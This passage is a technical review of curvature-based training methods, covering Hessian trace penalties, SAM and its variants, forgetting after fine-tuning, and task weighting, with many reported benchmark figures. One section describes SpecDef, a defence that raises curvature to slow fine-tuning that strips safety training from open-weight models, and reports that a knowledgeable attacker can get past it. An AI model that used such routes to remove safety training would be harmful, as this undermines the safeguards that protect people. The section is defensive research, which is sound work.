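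### Training with a trace penalty

Training on the Hessian trace requires third derivatives, because the software has to differentiate Hutchinson's estimate zᵀHz, which already contains the second derivatives used to measure the trace. This extra differentiation multiplies the computation by a small factor and requires keeping the earlier intermediate results in memory.

The estimate is also noisy. For the two-weight loss (ab − 1)² at a = b = 1, the true gradient of the trace is (4, 4). With z = (1, 1) the estimated gradient is (12, 12), and with z = (1, −1) it is (−4, −4), which points in the opposite direction to the true gradient. The average of these two estimates equals the true gradient.

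Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the trace of each layer's block of the Hessian, summed over the layers. With equal weights, this sum is the trace of the whole Hessian, but processing the layers separately saves memory. To save time, they applied the penalty only at intervals. They also tried penalising only the middle half of the layers, whose spectra looked most like that of the full network, and the results were about the same or slightly better.

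*Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace* (Liu, Yu and Lin, 2023) used the same estimator and a faster version that includes only a small random selection of layers and weights at each step. Training with the faster version took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary training.

| Study | Network | Dataset | Test error without penalty | Test error with penalty |
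|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 18.20% | 15.11% |
| Sankar and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 11.97% | 11.95% |
| Sankar and colleagues | VGG11 with batch normalisation | CIFAR-100 | 45.25% | 44.98% |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 6.00% | 4.41% |
| Liu and colleagues | WRN-28-10, a wide residual network | CIFAR-100 | 25.39% | 19.69% |

Only the first of Sankar's gains is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Their four other tests, on simpler image datasets, showed improvements of 0.06 to 0.26 percentage points, which are also not clearly larger than that variation.

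Liu's gains are larger, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the baseline seems weak. The team that introduced SAM trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 with plain SGD for the same number of passes and got an error of 18.8%, which is lower than Liu's network got even with the penalty. Second, most of the gain remained when the penalty was much weaker. In the version that needs the least compute, a given weight takes part in only one or two of every 10,000 estimates, and the published algorithm doesn't scale the result up to compensate. The average penalty was therefore thousands of times weaker than in the full version, which used the same μ, but the error on CIFAR-10 was only slightly higher, at 4.63% instead of 4.41%. This suggests that a lower trace may not have produced most of the gain.

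On WikiText-2, the version that needs less computation lowered the test perplexity of a small recurrent language model from 95.65 to 94.86. Label smoothing, a standard method that discourages overconfident predictions, reached 95.03.

### Penalising only the top layer

Wang and colleagues found the random estimate too noisy for training and looked for an exact formula. One exists for the top layer, which turns the network's final features f into logits by a matrix multiplication. For one example with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_K, the trace of that layer's Hessian is

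‖f‖² · (1 − p₁² − … − p_K²)

This requires no extra differentiation, since the network already computes f and p. The logits are linear in the top layer's weights, so the residual term for this layer is zero and there is no negative curvature to cancel the positive curvature.

The formula also implies that the network can lower the penalty by shrinking its features or by becoming more confident. Confidence reduces the second factor, from 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely to about 0.02 when one class has probability 0.99. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty also flattens the lower layers, because it changes the features those layers produce. In a three-layer network on a toy problem, penalising the top layer eventually reduced the total trace almost as much as penalising every layer did.

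The method was tested in adversarial training with vision transformers, measuring accuracy on images that an attacker had altered. For the larger model on ImageNet, under one of the two types of attack tested, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.8%, against 46.2% for the best competing method. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, at 75.8% against 75.4%. Training ran about 5% slower and used no more memory. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most differences between the methods were within the uncertainty of the test set.

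This is a good result for a penalty that adds almost no computation. It is weaker evidence that curvature caused the improvement, because limiting the size of the features could help for other reasons.

### Averaging the loss over a neighbourhood

As in the PAC-Bayes argument, adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every weight raises the average loss by about ½σ² · trace(H), so training with this noise penalises the trace without computing second derivatives. Each training step draws new noise and uses the gradient at the shifted weights, which needs no more computation than ordinary SGD. But a random direction is usually flat. In the million-weight example above, the average curvature over random directions is 600 divided by a million, or 0.0006, compared with 10 in the sharpest direction. The noise therefore has to be large before the penalty matters, and the second-order approximation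 may be poor for noise that large.

Entropy-SGD also looks at a neighbourhood, but weights it towards places with low loss. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, began from a measured spectrum much like those in Sagun's papers. In a convolutional network with about 47,000 weights trained on MNIST, roughly 94% of the eigenvalues were within 0.0001 of zero. The largest was almost 40 and the most negative was −0.46. Since good solutions seemed to lie in wide valleys, they designed an objective that favours such valleys. It maximises the local entropy

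F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − ½γ‖w − w′‖²) dw′

The integral is large when many points w′ near w have low loss, and γ sets how near they must be. It can therefore be larger in a wide valley than in a deeper, narrower one. Plain averaging, by contrast, can create a false minimum on the ridge between two narrow valleys, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out.

Near a minimum the integral has a simple form. If the loss is roughly quadratic there, maximising F is the same as minimising

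L(w) + ½[log(γ + λ₁) + … + log(γ + λₙ)]

The logarithm makes the method penalize outlier eigenvalues less heavily than a trace penalty does. With γ = 1, the penalty's gradient with respect to an eigenvalue of 39 is one fortieth of its gradient with respect to an eigenvalue of zero. When γ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the logarithms are nearly linear and the method approximates a trace penalty.

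Nobody can compute the integral for a real network, but its gradient depends only on the average position of the low-loss points near w. Entropy-SGD estimates that average with an inner loop of 5 to 20 noisy SGD steps, while a pull of strength γ keeps them close to w. It then moves w towards the average. Chaudhari and colleagues report test errors comparable to competitive baselines and, on recurrent networks, training about twice as fast as SGD. Matching the baselines on test error is a modest result, since the method was designed to generalise better.

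### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the average over a neighbourhood with its worst point. SAM's objective is

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where the radius ρ is usually around 0.05. Finding the true maximum would be far too slow, so the derivation makes two approximations.

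1. Replace L(w + ε) with its first-order approximation, L(w) + εᵀg, where g is the gradient. Its maximum is a step of length ρ straight uphill, ε̂ = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Differentiate L(w + ε̂) with respect to w. The exact answer has an additional term, because ε̂ itself depends on w through the gradient. That term involves the Hessian, and SAM drops it.

What remains is a short algorithm. Compute the gradient, step uphill by ε̂, compute the gradient there, return to w, and take an ordinary step with the second gradient:

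w ← w − η∇L(w + ε̂)

Each update needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an SGD update. In an early experiment, Foret and colleagues put the dropped term back and the results got worse.

The valley e^(−x)y² shows how SAM lowers curvature. At x = 0 and y = 0.01, near the valley floor, the slope in the x direction is −0.0001, so gradient descent barely moves towards the flatter end. With ρ = 0.1, SAM's uphill step goes almost straight up the side of the valley to y ≈ 0.11, where the slope in x is about −0.012. SAM therefore moves towards the flatter end about 120 times as fast as gradient descent. Self-stabilisation at the edge of stability relies on the same slope, but there the optimiser's own oscillations carry the weights up the valley's sides.

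To compare SAM with SGD at equal compute, Foret and colleagues allowed SGD twice as many passes through the data and reported the better of its normal and doubled runs. On CIFAR-100 with basic data augmentation, SAM lowered the error of WRN-28-10 from 18.8% to 16.5% and that of a larger network, PyramidNet, from 19.7% to 14.6%. It also helped networks that already used strong augmentation and regularisation. These results are the best evidence that a sharpness-based objective can improve an image classifier, but they don't show that lower sharpness caused the improvement.

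### Which curvature does SAM reduce?

The two approximations change what SAM does. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) worked out which solutions each version is biased toward among those that fit the data equally well.

| What the method minimises or does | Curvature it reduces |
|---|---|
| Highest loss within distance ρ | largest eigenvalue |
| Loss after a step of length ρ up the gradient | smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
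| Average loss at distance ρ in a random direction | trace |
| SAM's update with the full batch | largest eigenvalue |
| SAM's update with one example at a time | trace |

Near a minimum, a step of length ρ up the gradient raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the curvature along the gradient. The surprising result in the second row arises because an optimiser can reduce this increase without flattening anything, by turning the gradient towards the least curved direction. SAM avoids this because its update drops the term through which the optimiser would control the gradient's direction. The gradient instead turns towards the top eigenvector, and the largest eigenvalue then falls. Stepping along the gradient and dropping this term are both approximations, and together they give the intended result even though each is misleading on its own.

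The last row can be explained simply when the network has one output and fits every example exactly. Each example's Hessian then has a single non-zero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. Lowering this eigenvalue for every example therefore lowers the average of these traces, which is the trace of H.

These results hold for small ρ and η, and the reduction in curvature takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, which is 4,000 for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. They don't cover the batch sizes between one and the full dataset that people normally use. Still, they may explain why Kaur and colleagues found that SAM helped a VGG11 with small batches but not large ones. The theoretical bound that motivated SAM concerns the average rise in loss at nearby weights, which is closer to what SAM reduces with small batches.

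### Why similar penalties fail

To first order in ρ, SAM's second gradient is g + ρHg/‖g‖, which is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖. Even so, penalising the length of the gradient often works less well than SAM, and so does weight noise. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) traces both failures to the residual term R, the part of the Hessian that contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs.

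The first experiment compared ResNet-50 classifiers that used ReLU with ones that used GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape to ReLU. Without a gradient penalty, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew stronger, up to ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU.

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Software also returns zero at the jump, so an exact Hessian-vector product contains no information about what would happen if a unit switched on or off. SAM works with both ReLU and smooth units because it compares gradients at two separate points, which captures the effect of units that switch between them.

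Dauphin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the second derivative that the software returns. They added a smooth bump around zero to ReLU's second derivative and set GELU's to zero, which left the networks' outputs and gradients unchanged. Under the penalty, the altered ReLU nearly matched normal GELU, and the altered GELU did as poorly as normal ReLU. Because only the second derivatives were changed, this is strong evidence that the residual term matters.

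With trace penalties, by contrast, it helped to leave out R, the rest of the Hessian. On ImageNet, penalising only the trace of the Gauss-Newton term G raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while penalising the trace of the whole Hessian, or adding weight noise, barely helped. The trace of G is easy to estimate because it is the average squared length of the gradient when the labels are drawn at random from the network's own predictions. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that the update should use R but the objective shouldn't penalise it. The full penalty may also have helped less because the trace of R can be negative, so an optimiser can lower the total by making it more negative, without reducing the trace of G.

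The older argument for weight noise leaves out R because R vanishes when a network fits its data perfectly. Language models and networks trained on ImageNet don't fit their data perfectly, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

### Pre-training language models

SAM worked well on images but, at first, not on language models. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, pre-trained transformers on web text and found that SAM did worse than AdamW after the same number of steps, even though each SAM step took twice as much compute. SAM gave the best results with its radius set to zero, which is equivalent to not using it.

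They explain this by splitting SAM's extra term, ρHg/‖g‖, into a part from G and a part from R. The two parts were similar in size in vision transformers, but in language models nearly all of the term came from G. The easiest way to shrink G is to make predictions more confident, whether or not they are right. The two parts also tended to point in opposing directions, so shrinking G worked against any flattening through R.

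Singh and colleagues' remedy, Functional-SAM, changes how SAM computes the second gradient. The gradient of the loss combines the derivatives of the outputs with the errors in the predictions. SAM computes both at the shifted weights, whereas Functional-SAM computes only the derivatives there and keeps the errors from the original weights. This removes the reward for overconfidence without extra computation. Singh and colleagues also rescaled the uphill step with Adam's scale factors, so that the step uses the same measure of distance as the optimiser.

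The table gives the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens.

| Weights, excluding embeddings | AdamW | SAM | Functional-SAM with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.53 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.08 | 3.08, after a gradual increase in ρ | 3.05 |

For a 24-million-weight model in a second set of runs, SAM had the lowest sharpness but also the highest loss:

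| Method | Loss | Sharpness | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Functional-SAM with rescaling | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

These comparisons use equal numbers of steps, and the gain probably disappears at equal compute. In the second set of runs, the amount of text grew with the size of the model, so the 118-million-weight model trained on roughly two to three times as many tokens as before. AdamW's loss fell by 0.16, from 3.28 to 3.12, while switching to Functional-SAM for the original 10,000 steps lowered it by only 0.03. Someone with twice the compute and more text would do better to keep AdamW and train for longer. Functional-SAM could still be worthwhile when text is scarcer than compute, but the experiments don't test that case because the models saw each batch only once.

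### Forgetting after fine-tuning and compression

Flatness has a more direct use, one that requires no assumption about generalisation, when someone will change the weights after training. Fine-tuning moves the weights by some vector Δ. If the gradient of the loss on the original data is small, that loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, so lower curvature along Δ means less forgetting.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 20 to 150 million weights using AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned them on five datasets. They compared AdamW and SAM models that had learned the new data equally well. When 60-million-weight models pre-trained on 192 billion tokens were fine-tuned on computer code, the pre-training loss rose by 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than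 the AdamW models, and sometimes slightly worse.

SAM also used twice the compute here, but this matters less than it did for pre-training loss, because extra steps would not have let the AdamW models match SAM. The AdamW models became more fragile the longer they trained, and on three of the five datasets, pre-training beyond a certain point made them worse after fine-tuning. SAM also forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pre-training loss, so its benefit does not come only from training more slowly.

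Measurements of the Hessian partly support the explanation. Curvature along the fine-tuning direction was lower with SAM, but the quadratic formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, especially after long AdamW runs. The formula therefore works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the end of training, when the learning rate falls. Using SAM only for the last 10% of steps adds about 10% to the cost and kept much of the improvement. Watts and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2 1B, a model that had already seen four trillion tokens, by using SAM for a final 50 billion. That adds only about 1% to the total compute. The resulting model scored 42.9 on average across standard benchmarks, against 43.2 with the usual recipe, but lost less when they changed it afterwards:

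| Later change | Reduction in lost benchmark performance with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (following instructions) | 35% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 40% |

Results for a fourth fine-tuning dataset, about music, are unclear because Watts and colleagues count it as an improvement in one place and as an exception in their conclusion. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the benefit extends to reinforcement learning.

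Faster versions of SAM are also appearing. *Temperon* (2026) reports the same quality as full-time SAM in a third less time. If SAM doubles training time, this would still take about a third longer than ordinary training.

However, an explicit curvature term may not be necessary. Watts and colleagues got similar benefits from AdamW by raising the peak learning rate, which limits sharpness through the edge of stability, or by shortening the final phase in which the learning rate falls. A final phase lasting 5% of training led to the least forgetting, whereas 20% gave the lowest pre-training loss. Neither change requires extra compute, so both are baselines that SAM should beat when the goal is a model that tolerates later changes.

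## Can the objective respond to the spectrum during training?

A fixed curvature penalty keeps the same strength from the first step to the last, although the spectrum changes a great deal in between. An adaptive objective changes its own terms during training in response to a measurement:

Lₜ(θ) = w₁(sₜ)L₁(θ) + … + w_K(sₜ)L_K(θ) + μ(sₜ)R(θ)

Here θ denotes all the network's weights. The signal sₜ is a property of the curvature at step t, such as the sharpness or the trace. Each Lₖ is the loss on one task or one kind of data, and the coefficient wₖ sets how much that loss counts. R is a curvature penalty, and μ is its strength. Changing the share of one kind of text in the training data has the same average effect as changing its wₖ.

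Published methods fall into three groups by how often they measure curvature. The simplest methods measure it once and use the result to design an objective that stays fixed. Others repeat the measurement at intervals, for instance after each task. Methods with a full feedback loop measure curvature at every step, or nearly every step, and adjust the objective immediately.

Very few published methods reach the third level, and most of those use the size of the gradient or the loss as a stand-in for curvature. The clearest exceptions are a set of loss weights that, according to the theory behind them, hardly change during training, and an adaptive trace penalty that did no better than a fixed one.

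### Protecting what a network has already learned

A network that trains on task A and then on task B often loses its ability at A, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which penalises movement away from the old weights θ*:

J(θ) = L_B(θ) + ½c · [F₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + … + Fₙ(θₙ − θₙ*)²]

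Fᵢ estimates the curvature of the old loss along weight i, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is computed from squared gradients and, for the usual losses, approximates the i-th diagonal entry of the Gauss-Newton term. Weights that mattered a lot for task A become hard to change, while the others can still move freely.

Suppose the old loss is ½(100x² + y²), with its minimum at (0, 0), and the new loss is ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²], with its minimum at (1, 1). With c = 1, the penalty equals the old loss. Setting the slopes of the new loss plus the penalty to zero gives 100x + (x − 1) = 0 and y + (y − 1) = 0, so x ≈ 0.01 and y = 0.5. The network moves about 1% of the way from the old minimum to the new one in the sharp direction, x, and half of the way in the flat direction, y.

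| Method | Final weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 1) | 50.5 | 0 |
| Curvature-weighted penalty | (0.01, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Equal penalty on both weights, tuned to the same old loss | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off on altered versions of MNIST in their replication, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

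The example works perfectly because the old loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. In a real network, the curvature estimate becomes outdated as the weights move. For instance, the old task could have the two-weight loss (ab − 1)², with old weights a = b = 1. Both diagonal curvatures are 2, so with c = 1 the penalty is (a − 1)² + (b − 1)².

If the new task moves the weights to (2, 0.5), the old loss is still zero, but the penalty is 1.25. If it moves them to (2, 2), the old loss rises to 9 and the penalty is only 2. Measuring the curvatures again at (2, 0.5) would give 0.5 and 8, but that requires the old data, and people often use this kind of penalty because they no longer have it.

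Even a fresh estimate can be hard to use directly. *Layers Matter* (2026) proves that, for a penalty with one strength per layer, the strength should be proportional to the layer's largest eigenvalue when guarding against the most damaging direction in each layer. But these eigenvalues are noisy, and in standard networks they differ by a factor of more than 100 between layers. Setting the strengths in proportion to them would over-protect the sharpest layer. The paper's method therefore fits a smooth trend across the layers, with a single adjustable number, instead of using the measured values directly.

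### Choosing a data mixture before training

When the old data are available, the usual remedy for forgetting is to mix some of them into the new training set. Kalra and colleagues used curvature to estimate how much old data is needed. Let Δ be the update from training on a loss L₂. The relative critical learning rate is the smallest η at which the step from θ to θ − ηΔ raises a different loss L₁, and the relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by that η. A high value means that even a small step along the L₂ update raises L₁.

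Their measurements on the pre-trained OLMo-2 7B, described in the first section, were of this kind, with L₂ as the loss on a mixture of mathematics and web text. The web-text loss limited the step size most when the mixture contained little web text, but mathematics and other test tasks limited it most when the mixture was almost all web text. The two limits were equal at about 70% web text, which allowed the largest step that damaged none of the tasks.

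Kalra and colleagues then checked this prediction by training the model on a billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. The best compromise between scores on two benchmarks was a web-text share of about 0.6 with a learning rate of 0.00003. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were highest with little web text and a high learning rate, which took the model out of the region where its web-text loss stayed low. Scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, held up best when the model stayed inside that region.

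The prediction of 0.7 against a result of 0.6 is encouraging, since the measurement needs only forward passes and no trial runs. But the comparison covers one model and one pair of data sources, and the best share depends on how much someone values mathematics over general knowledge. For the more varied mixture in OLMo-2's own mid-training, the same method gave 0.6, close to the 0.5 its developers had used. Kalra and colleagues have not tested this prediction on benchmarks.

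Like ordinary critical sharpness, the measure depends on the direction of the update as well as on curvature. In a second-order approximation, it equals ΔᵀH₁Δ/Δᵀg₁, where g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of L₁. It therefore rises when the update is nearly perpendicular to g₁, even if H₁ stays the same. Suppose two losses both have curvature 1 in every direction, and their gradients are perpendicular and of length one. If a share p of the data comes from the first source, the measure gives:

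| Share p | Relative critical sharpness, first loss | Relative critical sharpness, second loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 8.2 |

The curves cross as they did for OLMo-2, even though neither loss is sharper than the other. This hardly matters for choosing a mixture, since conflicting gradients are also a reason to add old data. But it means the OLMo-2 result is only partial evidence for using the Hessian.

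The experiment also belongs to the first level, because each run kept its initial mixture and all the measurements came from the checkpoint before training. Repeating the search every few hundred steps could adjust the mixture during training, but Kalra and colleagues did not try this.

### Making later fine-tuning slow

A developer might also want high curvature, to slow down fine-tuning by others. When a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it to remove its safety training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to slow such fine-tuning by raising the curvature before release. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α and inserts an extra layer next to each matrix to cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay the same, but its Hessian has far larger eigenvalues.

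This is a practical use of the rescaling with which Dinh and colleagues argued against flatness as a measure of generalisation. In the two-weight example from that discussion, changing the weights from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) raises the sharpness from 2 to a million, so the largest stable learning rate falls from 1 to 0.000002.

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which earlier training had removed hazardous biological knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored the knowledge in roughly 25 to 120 steps. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, training broke down in all three runs at each of five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. SpecDef changed the model's benchmark scores by a point or less. AdaHessian, Sophia and Muon, optimisers that adapt to the shape of the loss or of the weight matrices, didn't overcome the defence once α was high enough.

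SpecDef has two large limitations. It slows harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning, because the higher curvature affects every kind of data. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only linearly with the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence, so a better version of the same idea would have the same weakness. They recommend SpecDef for preventing accidental loss of safety training, but say it gives no security guarantee against a determined attacker.

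SpecDef changes the weights instead of the loss function, and it doesn't respond to anything during training. It matters for adaptive objectives mainly because it shows how much raw curvature can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

### Weighting tasks by their curvature

When one network learns several tasks, those with large gradients or high curvature can dominate. *Curvature-informed multi-task learning for graph networks* (New, Pekala and colleagues, 2022) examines this in networks that predict several properties of a crystal or molecule at once. It estimates the Hessian trace of each property's loss with respect to the shared weights, using about 500 random vectors per estimate.

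The traces differed greatly between properties and often changed sign during training, even as the training errors fell fairly smoothly. New and colleagues suggested that future models could take these differences into account, but they gave every task a weight of 1. Their measurements are also evidence against the most obvious rule, weighting each task by the inverse of its trace, because this would mean dividing by a number that passes through zero and would sometimes give a task a negative weight.

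Several methods avoid this problem by using the neural tangent kernel. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's outputs, one row per training example. The kernel is K = JJᵀ, which has one row and one column per example. Its eigenvalues are never negative, and the non-zero ones are the same as those of JᵀJ, which for squared error is the Gauss-Newton term up to a constant. If the steps are small and the kernel stays roughly constant, the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt) over training time t, so the network learns faster along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues.

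*When and why PINNs fail to train* (2020) applies this to physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation. Their loss has one term for violating the equation and another for violating the boundary conditions. In a simple test problem, the kernel eigenvalues for the equation were far larger than those for the boundary, so the network fitted the equation long before the boundary conditions. The proposed remedy is to weight each term by the trace of the whole kernel divided by the trace of that term's part. If the traces are 99 and 1, the weights are about 1.01 and 100, and both weighted traces equal 100.

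The algorithm can update these weights at every step or less often, such as every ten steps. But its theory concerns very wide networks, whose kernel hardly changes during training. In a network with 500 hidden units, the kernel's eigenvalues after 10,000 steps were almost the same as at the start. The weights would therefore be almost constant, and computing them once would work nearly as well. *A Systematic Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Network Architectures* (2026) shows that this kind of weighting is still in use.

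Other work on physics-informed networks raises doubts about whether reweighting is the right response. *Quantifying constraint hierarchies in Bayesian PINNs via per-constraint Hessian decomposition* (2025) reports a case where the data term still supplied most of the curvature even though the equation term had a very high weight. It leaves curvature-based weighting to future work. *AutoBalance* (2025) also attributes slow training to mismatched Hessian spectra, but it gives each loss term its own adaptive optimiser and combines the resulting updates.

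Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NTKMTL*, come closer to a feedback loop. At every step they find the largest kernel eigenvalue λᵢ of each task and set the task's weight to √(λ̄/λᵢ), where λ̄ is the average over tasks. A faster version measures the kernel only at the features that all the tasks share. The table gives the average loss of performance relative to training a separate model for each task, so negative numbers are gains.

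| Benchmark | Tasks | Equal weights | Random weights | Best earlier method | NTKMTL | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (indoor scenes) | 3 | 5.6% | 7.8% | −6.1% | −7.0% | −5.4% |
| CityScapes (street scenes) | 2 | 22.6% | 24.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 40 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% | −0.8% | 0.2% |
| QM9 (molecules) | 11 | 179.8% | 222.6% | 38.9% | 56.7% | 30.7% |

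These results are good, but they are weaker evidence about the spectrum than the method's description suggests. To save computation, the main version treats the whole batch as a single example. The kernel then has one entry, the squared length of one gradient, so the rule reduces to giving less weight to tasks with long gradients. The faster version uses four groups per batch, so its kernel is a four-by-four matrix.

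The square root also looks doubtful. Qin and colleagues derive it from a formula in which doubling a task's weight makes it learn four times as fast. For squared error, doubling a loss doubles its gradient and so only doubles the speed, consistent with the 2020 work on physics-informed networks. The rule gives two tasks with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 weights of 0.71 and 7.1, so their speeds would be 71 and 7.1. This only partly balances the tasks, reducing a hundredfold gap in speed to a tenfold one.

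On CelebA, weights drawn at random did better than equal weights. Varying the weights can help even when the variation carries no information about the tasks, so a comparison with constant weights can't show that a measurement was useful.

### Penalties and radii that change at every step

The most direct test of an adaptive curvature penalty is a small one. Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty R equal to the Hessian trace of the top layer multiplied by the squared size of that layer's weights. One version used a fixed strength of 0.0001. The adaptive version set the strength at each step to

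μₜ = L/R

so that the penalty's value always matched the loss L. It treated μₜ as a constant when computing the gradient, and limited the penalty's gradient to 30% of the length of the loss gradient.

Each version had three runs of 250 passes through the data. Validation accuracy was at least 79% after 84 of the 750 passes with the fixed penalty, 21 with the adaptive one and 3 with plain SGD. These counts are a weak basis for ranking the two versions of the penalty, because each reached 79% in only one of its three runs. Late in training, all the penalties Han and colleagues tried were slightly more accurate than SGD on average, but much closer to it than to SAM. SGD averaged 78.1% and SAM averaged 80.5%.

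The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation either, since the two versions also differed in strength and in the limit on the gradient. One possible reason for the poor result is that the penalty's gradient, (L/R)∇R, shrinks with the loss. Once the network fits nearly all its training images, the penalty almost disappears, just when differences between solutions might matter most for new data.

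Some methods adapt SAM's radius ρ, the distance it steps uphill before computing its second gradient. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Rossi, Campelo and Oliveira (2026) compare how much the uphill step raises the loss with how much it did at the previous training step. They multiply ρ by a constant if the rise is at least as large as before and divide ρ by that constant otherwise, keeping it within fixed bounds. Average accuracy rose by 0.23 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.14 on CIFAR-100 and 0.31 across ImageNet and four related test sets.

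Much of the average gain on CIFAR-100 comes from one variant of SAM whose fixed-radius accuracy was unusually poor, at 68.5% for one network compared with about 74% for the other variants. Without that variant, the average gain is about 0.57 points. On ImageNet, standard SAM's accuracy rose from 77.45% to 77.65%.

The signal that Rossi and colleagues call sharpness is, to first order, the ratio of two gradient lengths. On the loss ½λx², halving x halves the gradient, so the method shrinks its radius even though the curvature is still λ. In mini-batch training, successive gradients also differ by chance, so noise may cause much of the change in the radius.

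*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) reports better results than SAM with a rule that tends to do the opposite. It fixes how much the uphill step should raise the loss and lets the radius vary. To first order, raising the loss by b takes a step of length b/‖g‖, where g is the gradient, so the radius grows as the gradient shrinks. If both rules beat a fixed radius, the gains probably don't come from following curvature in the way either paper describes. Some of the gains may come from tuning, since an adaptive rule has extra settings to adjust.

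A changing radius can also be useful when the curvature doesn't change. Oikonomou and Loizou (2026), in *Curvature-Scaled Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, show that SAM with a fixed radius can't settle at the minimum of ½x². With a radius of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, x ends up alternating between about 0.033 and −0.033. They therefore shorten the uphill step near a minimum and limit its length where gradients are large.

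The method divides both of its steps by an upper bound on the curvature, computed from the gradient or the loss, and it provably converges. The loss-based version had the highest average accuracy in all four tests on small image classifiers. The bound comes from an assumption about how curvature relates to the gradient or the loss, so the method does not measure the Hessian.

### What could go wrong with feedback

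The computation needed to track the spectrum during training is less of an obstacle than it was. *Taming Curvature* (2026) tracks the largest eigenvalue of a transformer with fewer than five Hessian-vector products per measurement, by starting power iteration from the previous step's eigenvector. It uses the result to decide how to enlarge the network during training and does not change the loss. If a product takes about as much computation as a gradient, five products at every step would make training take about six times as much computation, while five every hundred steps would add 5%. Measuring each of ten tasks or data sources separately would take more.

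Measuring the curvature less often works only if it changes slowly. Zhang and colleagues, who adapted image classifiers to corrupted photographs, found that the main high-curvature directions at one step captured about 90% of the next step's Hessian. But their runs lasted only 25 steps, so there is little reason to expect the same figure over hundreds of steps.

Measurements that take little compute can also track slow changes in sharpness. *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) estimates sharpness from the step size that a simple line search accepts. On a logarithmic scale, this step size correlated with the largest eigenvalue at between −0.91 and −0.95 over training, but the method couldn't resolve small changes from one step to the next.

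Noise does more harm in some formulas than in others. Suppose the true curvature is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The estimate is right on average, but a coefficient of 1/sₜ would be 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. The objective would give the term a third too much weight on average, and the error would be larger for tasks with noisier measurements.

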